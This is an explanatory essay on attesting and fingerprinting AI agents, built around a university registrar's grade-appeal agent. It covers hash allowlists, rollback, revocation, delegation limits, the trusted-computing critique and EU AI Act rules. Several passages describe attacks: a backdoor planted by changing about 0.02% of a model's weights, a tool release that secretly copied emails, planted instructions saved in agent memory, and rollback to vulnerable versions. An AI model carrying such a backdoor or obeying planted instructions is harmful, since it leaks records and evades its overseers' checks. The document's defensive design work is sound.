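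Weights that differ only slightly from the approved ones can still be unsafe. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes an experiment by Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe in which changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters was enough to plant a backdoor. Testing might not reveal such a backdoor. Microsoft and Nvidia therefore advise companies to "establish provenance before behavior", meaning they should check where a model came from before they test it. If a model has no signature, they recommend recording its integrity as an open risk, which is a milder response than refusing it.

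### The price of strict matching

Suppose the parts of the registrar's agent change 120 times a year in total, and that each change stops the agent for four hours while somebody reviews it:

```
120 changes × 4 hours = 480 hours, or 24% of a 2,000-hour working year
```

Staff would probably soon start approving every mismatch without looking, including any attack among the 120.

A looser rule could accept any version that the usual publisher has signed. This would remove most of the delays for serving software and tools, but it would also admit a harmful release, such as the version of postmark-mcp that secretly copied emails, from a publisher who had behaved well until then. An attacker who obtained the publisher's signing key could also get a harmful release accepted.

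Most of the lost time comes from reviewing changes after installing them. If the office tests an update on a copy of the agent and adds the new hashes to the list before installing it, the update won't make the live agent fail the check. Mismatches then become rare enough for staff to take each one seriously. The office still has to test each update, and this method doesn't help when a patch can't wait.

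### Emergency updates, rollback and revocation

If someone discovers a serious vulnerability in the serving software, the only approved version may be the vulnerable one, and strict matching would keep the agent on it until the office approves a patch. The office therefore needs a faster procedure for urgent patches. For example, two people could sign a temporary entry for the patched version that gives the agent read-only access and expires after 72 hours, which leaves time for a proper test. The procedure should cover only patches signed by an outside publisher, because it is too easy to invent an urgent reason for editing a prompt.

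After the update, the old version's hash must come off the list of approved hashes. Otherwise, an attacker who gets onto the server can reinstall the old version and exploit its known vulnerability. The evidence would be genuine and fresh, and every hash would match an approved value.

If a patch breaks something, the office may want the old version back. It should then issue a new approval with a short expiry date, so that someone knowingly accepts the old version's security hole for a few days.

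An attacker could also restore last month's list, with the old entries still in it. To prevent this, the office can number each edition and have the gateway reject any edition numbered lower than the highest it has seen. The Update Framework, an established design for distributing software updates, works this way. Each edition also has an expiry date, so an attacker who blocks new editions can't keep an old one in force indefinitely.

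Revocation withdraws an approval before it expires. The *Agent Manifest SDK* distinguishes between a mismatch, an expired manifest and a revoked one, which is helpful because staff must respond differently to each. After a mismatch, they must find the part that changed, while an expired approval may only need renewing. A revoked approval means somebody has decided against the agent, so no routine procedure should reinstate it.

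The office also has to decide whether to revoke the fingerprint or one copy's credential. If the approved prompt is easy to manipulate, the office should revoke the fingerprint, which stops every copy of the agent. If one copy has saved a planted instruction in its memory, revoking that copy's credential is enough, since the other copies with the same fingerprint may be fine. AIP, an individual draft submitted to the IETF (2026), provides for immediate revocation of a compromised agent. The draft leaves preventing prompt injection to other software, so revocation only shortens an attack after somebody notices it.

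### Who writes the list, and who checks them

All these rules depend on the list of authorised fingerprints. An employee who can both edit the agent's prompt and add a fingerprint to the list can get any edit past the gateway.

The correct values come from several parties. The developer knows the correct hash of the weights, the supplier knows the correct hash of the tools, and only the office knows which prompt it approved. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) recommends that anyone relying on a signed claim first decide whether to trust the signer, then check the signature, and trust the signer less if the claim turns out to be false. This is sensible, but the office learns that a claim was false only after relying on it.

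The order matters because a valid signature alone proves little. An attacker could write a new weight custody manifest that approves a tampered program and sign it with two new keys, and both signatures would verify. The key service in Siddique's example therefore stores the identity of the manifest it accepts and gives no authority to a manifest that arrives with the request.

At the university, the contractor should change the agent, a member of the registrar's staff should approve the change, and the security team should run the gateway without being able to add entries. This prevents one dishonest employee from completing a change alone, though a small office may find the arrangement hard during the holidays.

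The security team could still rewrite the records of past decisions and sign them again, a weakness Oswal and Cadeddu admit in their own log. Sending a weekly copy to the university's auditors would be an easy safeguard.

A public log lets outsiders do that kind of checking. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes putting model signatures in a transparency log, so that a rogue insider can't release a model in the company's name without leaving a trace. Google notes that users can also use the log to confirm that they all received the same model, as with Apple's server images. For either benefit, the company has to watch for signatures it didn't make, and customers have to confirm that the signature on their copy is in the log. The log also doesn't show whether an approval was made carefully.

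The registrar's office could publish its own list in such a log, using salted hashes to keep the prompt secret. Students and auditors could then see who approved each version and when, and they would at least have reason to question an entry made at 2 a.m. shortly before a disputed grade change.

### Agents from other organisations

Suppose a scholarship foundation's agent requests a student's transcript. The agent isn't on the registrar's list, and the office can't test every partner's agents. The office could accept the foundation's own list, but then a dishonest foundation could approve any agent. Instead, a body that both sides trust could test agents and publish a shared list, as accreditation bodies do for degrees. A common format such as TRACE would let the office read the foundation's evidence, but the office would still have to choose whose approval to accept.

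Limiting permissions reduces how much depends on that choice. Under Tallam's rule, an agent that acts for somebody else has only those permissions that everyone in the chain of delegation holds:

```
student's consent:             {read transcript}
foundation's agent:            {read transcript, read family income}
assistant agent it calls:      {read transcript, send email}
permission at the registrar:   {read transcript}
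```

Microsoft's specification likewise allows permissions only to narrow along the chain. Even if the foundation's agent has a bad component, it can get only one transcript from the registrar, so the gateway can reasonably accept weaker evidence than it would for a grade change. However, Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying a chain of several delegations, so the university and the foundation would have to agree on their own method.

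### The objection from the trusted-computing debate

The main objection to attestation is that it would let companies decide what people can run on their own computers. Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, called trusted computing "treacherous computing" for this reason in 2002. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, warned in 2003 that it could also lock in customers. A company could, for instance, make its documents unreadable in a rival's word processor.

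Attestation makes this kind of exclusion easy, because a service can refuse every program whose hash isn't on its list. This may block malware, but it may also block a competitor's product or a version the owner has improved. In 2023 Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would have let websites request signed evidence about a visitor's browser and device. Mozilla and others opposed it, partly because sites could have used it to turn away unfamiliar browsers, and Google dropped the proposal later that year.

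WCM fits the critics' description closely. The supplier's signature determines which serving software may run the model on the university's own server. The university needs the supplier's approval to fix a bug itself or switch to a rival's faster program. Siddique told Pogorelec that WCM "protects the model from the customer".

Defenders can reply that a list is legitimate when whoever writes it is responsible for what it protects. The registrar's office has to keep student records safe, and refusing to give them to a modified agent is like locking the filing room. Nobody has to run that agent for any other purpose.

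In 2003 Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, proposed a technical remedy called "owner override", which would let a computer's owner make it report different software from what was really running. Websites and software companies could then no longer use attestation to control the owner, but the owner could still use it to detect changes made by intruders. This would work for the registrar's office, since the university owns the server and wants to know what it is really running. But a regulator or a supplier could not rely on the evidence, because the university could falsify it.

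For WCM, the supplier has a more practical answer: it wouldn't let the weights leave its own servers without such protection. That may be true, and some customers will be better off with a restricted model on their own hardware than with none. The answer is less comforting to a university that has depended on the supplier for years if the supplier refuses to approve a competitor's software.

The objection is therefore weak when a university writes a list for its own records and much stronger when a dominant supplier writes one for all its customers. Published criteria and a right to submit modified versions for testing would help. Listing required properties instead of particular products, as in property-based attestation, would also help.

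### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to pass a conformity assessment before they go on the market. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) explains when a changed system needs a new one. Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a later change that wasn't foreseen or planned in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Recital 128, a system modified in this way counts as new and should undergo a new assessment.

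The Act classes certain uses in education as high-risk, so an agent that judges grade appeals may well fall under these rules. They don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

The legal test and the fingerprint can give different answers:

| Change | Fingerprint | Substantial modification? |
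|---|---|---|
| A security patch planned in the first assessment | Different | No |
| An unplanned new model that no longer meets the accuracy requirement | Different | Yes |
| The office starts using the same agent to rank applicants | Same | Probably, because the purpose changes |
| The agent makes more errors because it gets more appeals | Same | Probably not, because nobody changed the system |

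A mismatch at the gateway can therefore raise the legal question but can't settle it. The exemption for planned changes is a good reason to write down in advance which updates the agent will receive and how the office will test them.

Ferrario proposes a different test of sameness, based on a system's purpose, what its provider has promised about qualities such as accuracy and fairness, and how well the system meets those promises. Under this test, the agent in the table's last row would no longer be the same system if its performance had fallen, even though all its parts were unchanged.

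The Act also has no rule for deciding whether two systems in use at the same time are the same. Suppose an agent at another university wrongly changes grades, and the authorities have to decide whether the registrar's agent needs the same correction. Matching fingerprints would be strong evidence that it does. If the fingerprints differ, the registrar's agent may still need the correction, because two agents with different prompts can share a fault.

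### NIST and the IETF

Work on agent identity in the United States is at an earlier stage. When Otsuka and colleagues surveyed it in April 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published a concept paper with five areas of focus but no instructions for implementing them. CAISI, a centre within NIST, had started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February.

Anyone can submit an individual draft to the IETF, and it expires after six months unless the author renews it. A draft becomes an official document only if it passes IETF review, and many never do.

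| Document | Status | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| RFC 9334 | Published by the IETF, for information | Roles and terms in remote attestation |
| RFC 9711 | Published by the IETF, on the standards track | The Entity Attestation Token |
| NIST concept paper | Concept only, as of April 2026 | Identity of AI agents |
| AIMS | Individual draft, with security sections unfinished in April 2026 | Credentials and life cycle of agents |
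| AIP | Individual draft of April 2026 | Agent identity, delegation and revocation |
| Agent identity framework | Individual draft | Which agent acted, and with whose permission |
| Sharif's draft on model attestation | Individual draft, expired on 2 October 2026 | Signing weights, training data and outputs |

The agent identity framework, also submitted to the IETF, lists gaps in current internet protocols, such as having no way to establish which agent performed an action. Sharif's draft covers the model more thoroughly than the other drafts, from training data to individual outputs.

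A university that buys an agent this year can use the contract to require evidence in the RFC 9711 format. If the contract required compliance with AIMS or AIP, it would have to name the exact draft version, because either draft could still change or expire.
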